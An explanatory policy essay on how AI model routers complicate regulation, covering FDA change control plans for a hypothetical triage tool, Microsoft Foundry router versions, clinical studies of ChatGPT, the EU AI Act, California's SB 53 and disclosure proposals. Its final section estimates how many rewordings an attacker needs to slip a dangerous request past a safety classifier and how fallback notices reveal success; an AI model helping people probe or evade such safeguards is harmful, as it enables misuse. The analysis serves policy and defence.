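A dated record of each change to a router is only useful if someone can judge whether the old test results still apply. Regulators of medical devices often make that judgement, because companies can't sell many kinds of medical software until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, except for uses such as record-keeping and some limited support for clinical decisions. A cloud service that routes questions of every kind is therefore probably not a medical device. But if a company uses that service to build a tool for spotting emergencies, the tool probably is a medical device, and the company would need the FDA's authorisation for it.

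### Locked models, unlocked product

*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 FDA discussion paper, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and doesn't change with use. Its examples are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce a different output after an update. Most AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were locked, and changing the algorithm usually required another review. The paper set no policy, but its definition provides a clear test to apply to a router.

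A routed product can fail either of the definition's two conditions even if every model behind it doesn't change. In all the rows below, the original models' weights stay the same.

| Arrangement | Does the same input always reach the same model? | Does the product change with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen router that considers only the request | Yes | No |
| The same, with usage limits | No, it depends on how many messages the user has sent | Yes, until the limit resets |
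| The same, with fallbacks for outages | No, it depends on which models are available | No |
| Router that learns from user feedback | Only until the next retraining | Yes |
| Frozen router, but the provider adds candidate models | Only until the next addition | No |

The first row shows that a product can use a router and still be locked. A frozen router and two frozen models form one larger fixed algorithm, which a company could test as a whole. GPT-5's router belonged in the fourth row at launch because OpenAI trained it continuously, and it also had usage limits.

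Most language models choose words with some randomness, so even without a router, one snapshot can answer the same question in different ways. On a strict reading of the definition, hardly any chatbot would count as locked. A more useful reading requires only that the same input always give the same probabilities of each answer, which a single snapshot with fixed settings can satisfy. In Microsoft's Foundry, the router also affects the settings. A customer can lower the temperature to make answers more repeatable, but Microsoft warns that the router ignores this setting whenever it picks one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models.

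Under the FDA's tests, as the agency summarised them in 2019, a software change may need a new review if it introduces or alters a risk of significant harm, affects a control that prevents such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance. The tests aren't limited to changes in a model's weights, so a routing change could meet any of them. For example, if a company relies on a safety classifier to send dangerous messages to a more careful model, the classifier's threshold is part of a risk control, and moving it could require a review.

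The FDA's paper also sorts medical software into four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences care. A tool that diagnoses or treats critical cases belongs in the highest category, and one that drives their handling belongs in the second-highest. Because the category depends on what the tool is for, a small, cheap model that answers one message in fifty would be in the same category as the main model.

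### A triage tool with two models

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads patients' messages and picks out the emergencies. In this invented case, model A finds 95% of emergencies and model B finds 88%. The company launches the tool with A alone. Later, a change to the routing policy sends 15% of emergencies to B. The share that the tool finds is then

**0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 88% = 93.95%**

or about 94%. A drop of one percentage point might not worry anyone.

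If the router picks the 15% at random, every patient's risk rises slightly. If a safety classifier instead sends the self-harm cases to B, the tool finds 88% of self-harm emergencies and still finds 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 emergencies, 150 involve self-harm. Model A would have missed seven or eight of those, and B misses 18. With either kind of routing, the tool misses about 60 of the 1,000 emergencies instead of 50, so the overall figure doesn't show whether a small loss is spread over everyone or a large one falls on suicidal patients.

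The example assumes that both models do as well on self-harm as on other emergencies. If B were better at self-harm and found 97% of those cases, the same routing rule would raise the total to 95.3%. OpenAI expected this kind of benefit when it rerouted distressed users of GPT-4o. The company in the example therefore needs B's score on the cases that the router will send it, rather than its average score. Some cases need both kinds of skill. A person who took an overdose of paracetamol last night and feels fine this morning needs an answer that is kind and recognises the danger to the liver.

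As in the earlier example of a one-point change, detecting the drop in the overall rate would take about 7,400 cases in each round of testing. By the same standard, detecting the drop from 95% to 88% among self-harm cases would take about 245 of those cases per round. The company would have to draw about 1,600 emergencies at random to get that many, so it would do better to collect self-harm cases deliberately.

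The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises companies to test on data that represents the intended patients, for example by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. Sorting the results by which model answered would reveal the problem quickly, but sorting them by these patient groups might not, since self-harm occurs in all of them. The company should also track false alarms, because a tool could find every emergency by flagging every message.

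### Getting approval for future changes

A rule that allowed no changes would keep old mistakes in place along with the good results. US law has offered an alternative since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new review each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current edition in August 2025. Both editions recommend the same three parts:

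- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks that it fixes in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The guidance isn't binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. According to the FDA's 2024 edition, a manufacturer that follows its plan can introduce the change and document it internally. If it doesn't or can't follow the plan, the FDA considers this a deviation that would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order. The guidance covers both automatic changes by software and changes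 made by people, so it doesn't rule out a router that retrains itself.

The next table illustrates what a plan for the invented triage tool could contain. It doesn't reflect any plan the FDA has authorised.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the router |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The company may send up to 15% of emergencies to model B, replace B with a named successor, or remove B. It may not add other models or let the router learn from live traffic. |
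| Modification protocol | Before each change, the company runs new test messages through the whole tool. The tool must find at least 93% of emergencies in every listed group, including self-harm, and stay below a set rate of false alarms. The company logs which model answered and keeps the old policy ready. |
| Impact assessment | Model B answers faster and keeps the tool running when A is down, but it misses more emergencies. If only B is available, a nurse reads the messages that mention self-harm. |

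Under this plan, the company could send a random 15% of emergencies to B, since the tool would still find about 94% in every group. It couldn't send all the self-harm cases there, because B finds only 88% of them, which is below the pass mark. The overall rate is the same for both policies, so only the pass mark for each group rules out the second. The company would still have to allow for chance, because with 250 test cases, a tool that truly finds 94% of emergencies could easily score anywhere from 91% to 97%.

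The first part of the plan is the hardest to write for an outside provider's models. The FDA wants the plan to describe specific changes, and "any model the provider adds" would probably be too vague. A company can't name a successor that doesn't exist yet, but it might list the properties a successor must have, such as a minimum context window and a minimum score for each group. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept that as specific enough.

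A company could avoid part of the problem by testing for the worst possible router. If the tool reads single messages, the company can run every candidate model on every test case and save the answers. The cases that all the models get right are safe under any routing policy. In the example, A misses 5% of emergencies and B misses 12%. The share that both models find is 83% if they miss different emergencies, and 88% if B misses everything that A misses. Neither reaches the pass mark of 93%, so this company has to test its router too. With a better second model, it might be able to change the router freely. The method doesn't work for long conversations, where an early switch affects everything that follows.

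The protocol also has to specify which earlier results each new version must match. If each version may find a share of emergencies up to one percentage point lower than the previous version did, five changes could lower that share from 95% to 90%. The FDA guards against a similar problem in its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an authorised one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version from before those changes. A company could likewise require every version of its tool to match the results the FDA originally reviewed.

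Users should hear about changes as well. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the authorised plan. Where appropriate, the labelling should also describe the changes made so far, the device's current performance and how users will learn of updates, for instance through a version history. The company behind a routed tool would have to keep its own version number, since a provider's version number can stay the same while the candidate models change.

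### What a version of Microsoft's router fixes

Microsoft's router in Foundry gives customers more control than ChatGPT does, so it is a fair test of whether a company could carry out such a plan. Microsoft has kept adding models to the router's current version, 2025-11-18.

Even Microsoft's own documentation made these changes hard to follow. In April 2026, Microsoft still wrote that the set of models in each version was fixed. But that month its setup guide listed 20 models under version 2025-11-18, including four new ones, and left out GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were back on the list in June. The text beside the list still gave the total as 18. Microsoft's list of router updates ended in November 2025. A company that watched the version number and the update list could have concluded that nothing had changed.

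Microsoft calls its two older router versions "frozen", meaning that it adds no models to them, but it does still remove models. When it retired five models in the summer of 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned that earlier router versions would lose them too. One of the five was GPT-5 Chat, one of the eight models in version 2025-08-07. Requests that this version used to send to GPT-5 Chat now have to go to one of the other seven. So even the most stable version on offer can send a patient's message to a different model from the one that answered the same message during testing.

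Customers can choose automatic updates, which move them to a new router version when Microsoft releases one. Microsoft warns that the change of models could affect performance and costs. Turning automatic updates off keeps the version number fixed, but Microsoft can still add models to that version.

The better safeguard is to limit the router to a chosen subset of models, which keeps new ones out. During an outage, the router picks a substitute from the same subset, so a patient's message doesn't reach a model the company hasn't approved. Microsoft recommends using the subset as a "compliance gate" and having the customer's security team approve each model.

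A subset fixes the candidates, but it doesn't necessarily fix how the router chooses among them. Microsoft says the router recalibrates its choices across the remaining models whenever a customer changes the subset. If a company removes a third model, C, some messages could therefore move from A to B, even if C never handled them. Microsoft also says it continuously expands the router's training data. It is unclear whether a customer who keeps the same version and subset could still receive a retrained router.

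The rules about which models qualify can change too. In April, the router used only OpenAI's models for agents that relied on Foundry's agent tools (Microsoft). By September, it could also use eligible models from Anthropic and open-source developers (Microsoft). If the triage tool used one of these tools to look up a patient's nearest clinic, its candidate models could have changed while the company's own software stayed the same.

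A model added to the router's list can also come with its own safeguards. In November the list included Claude Fable 5.1 (Microsoft), whose classifiers can block questions about biology. The router can pick Claude models only after the customer has deployed them. As of September, Foundry didn't support Anthropic's automatic fallback for Claude, and Microsoft describes its own failover as protection against temporary faults. A company that had deployed Fable 5.1 might therefore get a refusal if the router sent that model a question about poisoning.

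The model name in each response helps a company monitor the router. For OpenAI's models, the name can include the snapshot date, as in "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" (Microsoft). If the router begins sending 15% of emergencies to B, a company that logs the names has a 95% chance of seeing B's name within 19 emergencies. It would need thousands of emergencies to notice the drop in the overall rate.

### Quality mode or a single model

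Microsoft gives medical customers two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. It recommends the router's Quality mode for critical tasks such as medical summaries (Microsoft). In November 2025 it described this mode as ideal for "high-stakes domains like legal, healthcare, or finance" (Microsoft). Elsewhere, it recommends deploying a model without the router for work with compliance requirements.

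The two can be reconciled, because not every medical summary comes from a regulated device. But Quality mode is a poor choice for anyone who needs a product to stay the same. Because this mode ignores price, a stronger model that Microsoft adds could immediately take over a large share of the traffic. Patients might well get better answers, but the company would have no test results for those answers.

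Deploying one model directly is the simplest way to keep a validated configuration, but that doesn't last indefinitely either. In July 2025, Microsoft offered three policies for standard deployments of OpenAI's models. A customer could move to each new default version automatically, move only when the old version was retired, or never move, in which case the deployment stopped working on the retirement date. Because a hospital can't rely on a triage tool that stops working or accept an untested replacement, the manufacturer has to validate a successor before that date. A change control plan could let the manufacturer switch without waiting for a new FDA review.

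### Changes that the manufacturer didn't plan

The FDA wrote its guidance for devices that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time". A provider's change to a router fits this description poorly, because the manufacturer may not intend the change or even know about it in advance. The plan can cover such a change only if the manufacturer can hold it back until the tests are finished.

With Foundry's default settings, patients' messages could reach a new model before the company has tested it. If the company limits the router to a subset of models, it can delay additions for as long as it likes, but it can't delay removals. It could prepare for removals by testing the tool with each model missing in turn. For a subset of three models, that means three extra rounds of tests, which would also cover an outage of any one model.

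Panagiotidis, the cloud engineer whom InfoQ quoted on the August change, recommends treating a new set of models like any other software dependency. A team should record which model answered each test request, compare the results with the previous period's, and be ready to restrict the models if the results are unacceptable.

This resembles a modification protocol, except for the timing. Comparing results with the previous period reveals a problem only after the models have changed, but a device manufacturer needs to find it before any patient is affected. Even adding a model can cause problems. According to InfoQ, a new model with a smaller context window reduces the amount of text that any request can safely contain, which matters for a tool that reads long patient histories.

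The FDA has asked for comments on how to evaluate AI devices once they are in use, including those that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. One topic is performance drift, which involves detecting changes in both a device's inputs and its outputs. Monitoring only the inputs isn't enough for a routed tool, because patients may send the same kinds of messages in May as in April and get different answers from a different model.

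### Clinical studies that use ChatGPT

Medical researchers who test a chatbot through its ordinary app have less control than a device manufacturer. They can't choose a subset of models or delay a change, and often they can't tell which model answered. How much they can conclude about a particular model depends on what they recorded. The table uses GPT-5 in ChatGPT in October 2025 as an example.

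| What the researchers recorded | What the result describes |
|---|---|
| "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" | An unknown mixture of at least four models |
| The date, the subscription plan and the "Auto" setting | ChatGPT's routing policy at that time, applied to these questions |
| The date, the plan, "Thinking" selected by hand, and a message count below the limit | Most likely gpt-5-thinking |
| The exact model name in the API | One model, but without ChatGPT's router and other safeguards |

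Models behind one product name can perform very differently. For example, gpt-5-thinking scored far higher than gpt-5-main on HealthBench Hard, and a study that reported only "GPT-5" could have tested either.

Two careful studies could also appear to contradict each other. Suppose the fast model diagnoses 60% of cases correctly and the reasoning model 85%. One team uses the "Auto" setting while the router sends 40% of the cases to the reasoning model, and reports an accuracy of 70%. Another team repeats the study after OpenAI has changed the threshold, so that only 10% of the cases go to the reasoning model, and reports 62.5%. Readers might suspect that one team had made a mistake or that the model had got worse. If both teams had published the result for each case and the model that answered it, the cause would be obvious. But ChatGPT didn't always make clear which model had answered on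 the "Auto" setting.

The product can also change during a long trial. A trial that gave patients free ChatGPT accounts from October 2025 to March 2026 would have run through the December rollback of the router and the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. Patients who joined in the last month would, in effect, have received a different treatment from those who joined in the first. The researchers could compare early and late patients, but each group would be smaller than the trial was designed for.

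Paying subscribers' results could change even when they selected the same model by hand. For some weeks in early 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended setting. A study done in those weeks could report the model and setting correctly and still describe a product that OpenAI considered faulty.

Using the API avoids most of these problems, and a study of a particular model's medical knowledge should probably use it. The API is less suitable for studying what happens to patients who ask ChatGPT for advice, because the Princeton-led audit found that GPT-4o behaved very differently in ChatGPT and through the API. Researchers studying both the model and the product could test the same cases on the API and the app in the same week and report the results separately.

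## AI law: is the regulated thing the model or the product?

A medical regulator reviews a finished device, whatever models it contains. Recent laws on advanced AI mostly focus on the model instead, which works well when a product has only one. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for products, and a router doesn't fall clearly under either. California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most advanced models and has no separate rules for products.

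### Where a router falls in the AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system is closer to what customers would call a product, because it adds components such as a user interface to a model. The European Commission explains that an AI agent usually contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has an interface. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT is an AI system with several models inside it.

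OpenAI is therefore legally both the provider of its models and a "downstream provider". The second term includes companies that build their own models into their own systems, according to definitions published by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties for a model continue to apply inside the product, so OpenAI couldn't avoid them by offering a model only through ChatGPT. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

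The Commission uses "model" more broadly than engineers do. It treats a model as starting with the large pre-training run that gives it general abilities, and it counts everything the same company later does to it as part of the same model. If OpenAI sent half of gpt-5-thinking's traffic to a compressed copy, the copy would probably count as the same model, even if its answers were worse. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also count as one model, since they have the same weights. A router can therefore switch between snapshots without switching models in the legal sense.

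A router that only picks a model isn't a general-purpose model, because it does one narrow task. Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission excludes models that meet this test but can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Most safety classifiers would fall outside the definition for the same reason. But if a provider makes a classifier by fine-tuning one of its own general-purpose models, the classifier is arguably a later stage of that model. A fallback model such as Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose model, and its provider has the usual duties for it.

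Many of the models in Microsoft's Foundry router, including Claude, come from other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Choosing between finished models requires no further training, so running the router doesn't make Microsoft the provider of Claude.

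Companies can also benefit from where they draw the line between model and system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that told regulators its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database behind it. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ. A provider could similarly argue that it tested its model properly and that the router is ordinary software around it.

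### What providers report to the AI Office

The AI Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. The European Commission says providers can't avoid these rules by pointing to their safeguards, so classifiers like Fable 5's wouldn't exempt a model.

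These providers can comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta declined, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. The report must describe each version of the model on the market, including differences in safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both have to appear. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this explanation. The company also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and describes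 every safety measure and its limitations. If one model's safeguards make sense only with reference to another model, the company can cover both in one report, which would suit Fable 5 and its fallbacks.

Under the *Code of Practice*, signatories have to test the model both with and without its safeguards, comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard, including against people trying to get around it. The test conditions must also match the expected use, for example by giving the model the same tools it will have after release. If the company runs its own app, it has to keep monitoring the model there after release. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern of testing with and without safeguards when it audited Mythos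 5 without the new classifiers and Fable 5 with them.

These requirements concern systemic risks, four of which every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter doesn't require OpenAI to check whether GPT-5's router sent difficult medical questions to the better model. It's less clear whether the requirements cover ChatGPT's rerouting of distressed users, because the chapter lists public mental health among the examples companies should draw on when looking for further risks.

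Fallback models may receive the least scrutiny. A signatory doesn't need outside testers for a model it can show to be at least as safe as one it has already assessed, and a weaker model from the same family could often qualify. This makes sense for biological weapons, where less capable models are usually less dangerous, but such a model could still give worse medical advice to someone switched to it after reaching a usage limit.

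### If a provider loosens a classifier

Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 dangerous biology requests from reaching a provider's strongest model, but also flags 10% of harmless requests. The provider then loosens the classifier, without changing any model's weights, so that it stops 97 of every 100 dangerous requests and flags only 2% of harmless ones. Harmless requests now trigger 80% fewer fallbacks, but three times as many dangerous requests reach the strongest model.

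The table shows what this would mean for a provider that had signed the *Code of Practice* and whose strongest model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Does the change trigger it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an up-to-date description of the safeguards for the AI Office | Clearly | The description has to match the safeguards in use. |
| Take the change into account in ongoing risk assessment | Clearly | Assessment continues for as long as the model is in use. |
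| Reassess the company's overall safety framework | Arguably | This applies if the change makes the safeguards materially less effective and so undermines the framework. |
| Update the Model Report | Arguably | This applies if the change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. |
| Publish a new summary of the report | Arguably | This applies only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. |
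| Notify the Commission of a new model | No | The same provider still offers the same model. |
| Tell users | No | The chapter has no such duty. |

Whether the Model Report needs an update depends largely on what the provider wrote before release. If it listed a catch rate below 98% as a condition that would undermine its reasoning, a fall from 99% to 97% would require an update. If it listed only the discovery of a universal jailbreak, it could more easily argue that nothing material had changed, but the argument would be weak because three times as many dangerous requests get through. If the catch rate had stayed at 99%, the provider would have a good case for not updating the report.

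When a deliberate change to a model calls for an updated report, the provider has to finish the report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It then has to send the AI Office the report, with a dated changelog, within five business days of approving it. The *Code of Practice* treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so a provider would be less convincing if it objected that it had changed a classifier and not the model.

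If the provider decides the change isn't material, the AI Office may not hear about it for months. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and uses haven't changed.

Outsiders can't easily check such a decision. For example, Anthropic didn't publish the rate of missed requests when it updated its biology classifier in August 2026. The AI Office could ask for the test results.

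A stricter classifier would rarely trigger an update, because it reduces systemic risk. Customers can still lose a lot, as programmers did when Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier diverted harmless debugging requests. The chapter would not have required Anthropic to warn them.

### A high-risk product built on a router

The AI Act's main product rules are for high-risk systems, such as tools for sorting job applications. If a company builds such a system on Foundry's router and Microsoft then adds a model to the router's default set, the company would have to decide whether the change is a "substantial modification". If it is, the system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

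Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change counts only if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the company had described the new model in its first assessment, adding it later wouldn't count, much as under an FDA change control plan. Otherwise, the company would have to test whether the tool was still accurate enough. Switching the router from Quality mode to Cost mode would raise the same question, even though no model is new.

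Under the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice*, the company can ask a model provider that signed the Code for information it needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider normally has to answer within 14 days. Anthropic would probably have to explain how often its classifiers block the kind of text found in job applications. It is less clear that Microsoft would have to explain how its router chooses a model, because the chapter covers models.

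None of these product duties applies yet. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

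ChatGPT in ordinary use isn't a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but doesn't require them to say which model is answering.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer must publish the report before or at release, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

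A report would clearly be due if a developer added an unreleased frontier model to its router, even if the product kept its name. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-safety would have been a harder case, though users discovered it in September 2025, before this law took effect in January 2026. It might have counted as a substantially modified version of GPT-5 if it had its own weights, but if it was an existing model with different instructions, OpenAI could have argued that there was nothing new to report.

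Changing only the routing probably doesn't require a report. A router's threshold affects who gets a model's answers, but it doesn't modify the model in the usual sense. The strongest case for requiring one would be a provider that removed its classifiers altogether. Anthropic gives Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different names because of their safeguards, so a regulator could argue that the public had received a different version. However, SB 53 doesn't appear to define "substantially modified", and the argument would be much weaker for a small change in a threshold.

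The law leaves the question partly to developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could choose to count a major change to its classifiers as such a change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General make rules on some of the law's definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature.

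Loosening a classifier could create a problem under other parts of SB 53. The framework has to describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks, which, according to Goodwin, include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks. If a company weakened a classifier that its published framework relied on, it might have to revise the framework even without a new transparency report.

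### Complaints and lawsuits about switching

No court or consumer-protection agency appears to have ruled on undisclosed model switching, and no lawsuit mainly about it seems to have been widely reported. But many users have complained. In *OpenAI is quietly pushing GPT‑5 instead of GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber claimed that GPT-5 answered over 90% of the time when they had selected GPT-4o. Tech Edition (2025) reported similar objections from paying subscribers, who argued they weren't getting what they had signed up for. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, called for "serious legal and regulatory action", partly over the loss of model choice.

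Two lawsuits from June 2026 make related claims. In one, subscriber Karl Kahn accused Anthropic of misleading buyers of its $100 and $200 Max plans, which are supposed to include five and twenty times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan. He alleges that the real limits are much lower and that customers can't easily see how they use up their allowance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit*. Like the complaints of subscribers who suspect a model switch, his is about something customers pay for but can't easily measure.

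The other is Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed on 1 June. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it gave dangerous advice and collected children's data (OpenClassActions, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, 2026). It wants a court order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). To judge such a safety claim, a court might need to know which models and routing policy ChatGPT was using at the time.

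EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that existing consumer-protection laws apply to AI. In the United States, these laws generally ask whether a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. GPT-4o subscribers in September 2025 would have had a fairly good argument that they were misled, because they paid for a menu that named one model and sometimes got another. OpenAI could have replied that it had announced the rerouting at the start of the month and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The subscribers' argument became much weaker once OpenAI began labelling the rerouted answers.

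Customers would struggle to prove such a case from outside the company, but a court can order the company to hand over any logs it still has.

### Proposals for disclosure

Detailed proposals for regulating routers are hard to find. Most ideas come from users and engineers, or from rules that regulators could extend.

Users have mainly asked to be told which model answered. The forum poster also wanted an end to forced switching and "integrity of the interface selection". A rule requiring providers to show the model's name with every answer would be easy to follow, since their software already has this information. The rule would be most useful if the name identified the exact snapshot.

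The *Code of Practice* already includes a dated changelog, but it covers the Model Report and the safety framework, and signatories send it to the AI Office. A public changelog for routing policies could list changes to candidate models, fallbacks and default settings. With one, Foundry's customers could have seen when Microsoft added models to a version they thought was fixed, and medical researchers could match a study's date to the policy in force at the time. A router that learns continuously would need regular entries, perhaps showing the share of requests each model answered each week.

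EU consumer law provides some basis for requiring notice before a material change. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that changes a service for reasons other than keeping it in line with the contract must clearly inform the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company generally has to give advance notice and let the consumer cancel. A routing change could qualify if, for example, a subscriber lost automatic access to a reasoning model. Emergency safety measures would need an exception, since a provider can't wait a month to close a dangerous jailbreak.

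Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model answered, as does Panagiotidis, the cloud engineer. The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to keep descriptions of their safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, but not to record which model wrote each answer. Keeping such a record separate from the conversation would reduce the privacy risk.

The main objection is that disclosure helps people get around safeguards. If each rewording of a dangerous request has a 2% chance of getting past the classifier, a person needs 50 attempts on average, and can tell which one worked because the answer has no fallback notice. If the provider never gives notice, the person also has to work out which of the 50 answers came from the stronger model. That is hard in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory, but much easier in hacking, where the person can often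 run the code.

The objection is weak for capability routing. Telling a user that a fast model answered a tax question gives an attacker very little, although some people might use the information to get more expensive answers. The objection is strongest for details of a safety classifier, such as its threshold and training examples. The *Code of Practice* already allows companies to remove details from public summaries if publishing them would make safeguards less effective, while the AI Office normally gets the full report. A disclosure rule could likewise give users the model's name and give only regulators the threshold.

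When a safety fallback answers a prompt, naming the model reveals that the prompt triggered a safeguard, which helps attackers probe it. Anthropic judged this acceptable when it replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard with a visible fallback, though it later began charging for some refusals to discourage probing. A regulator worried about biological misuse could let providers delay the notice by a few days. Attackers would get slower feedback, and researchers could still remove the affected answers from a study. But the notice would come too late for a patient or programmer who must decide today whether to trust an answer.
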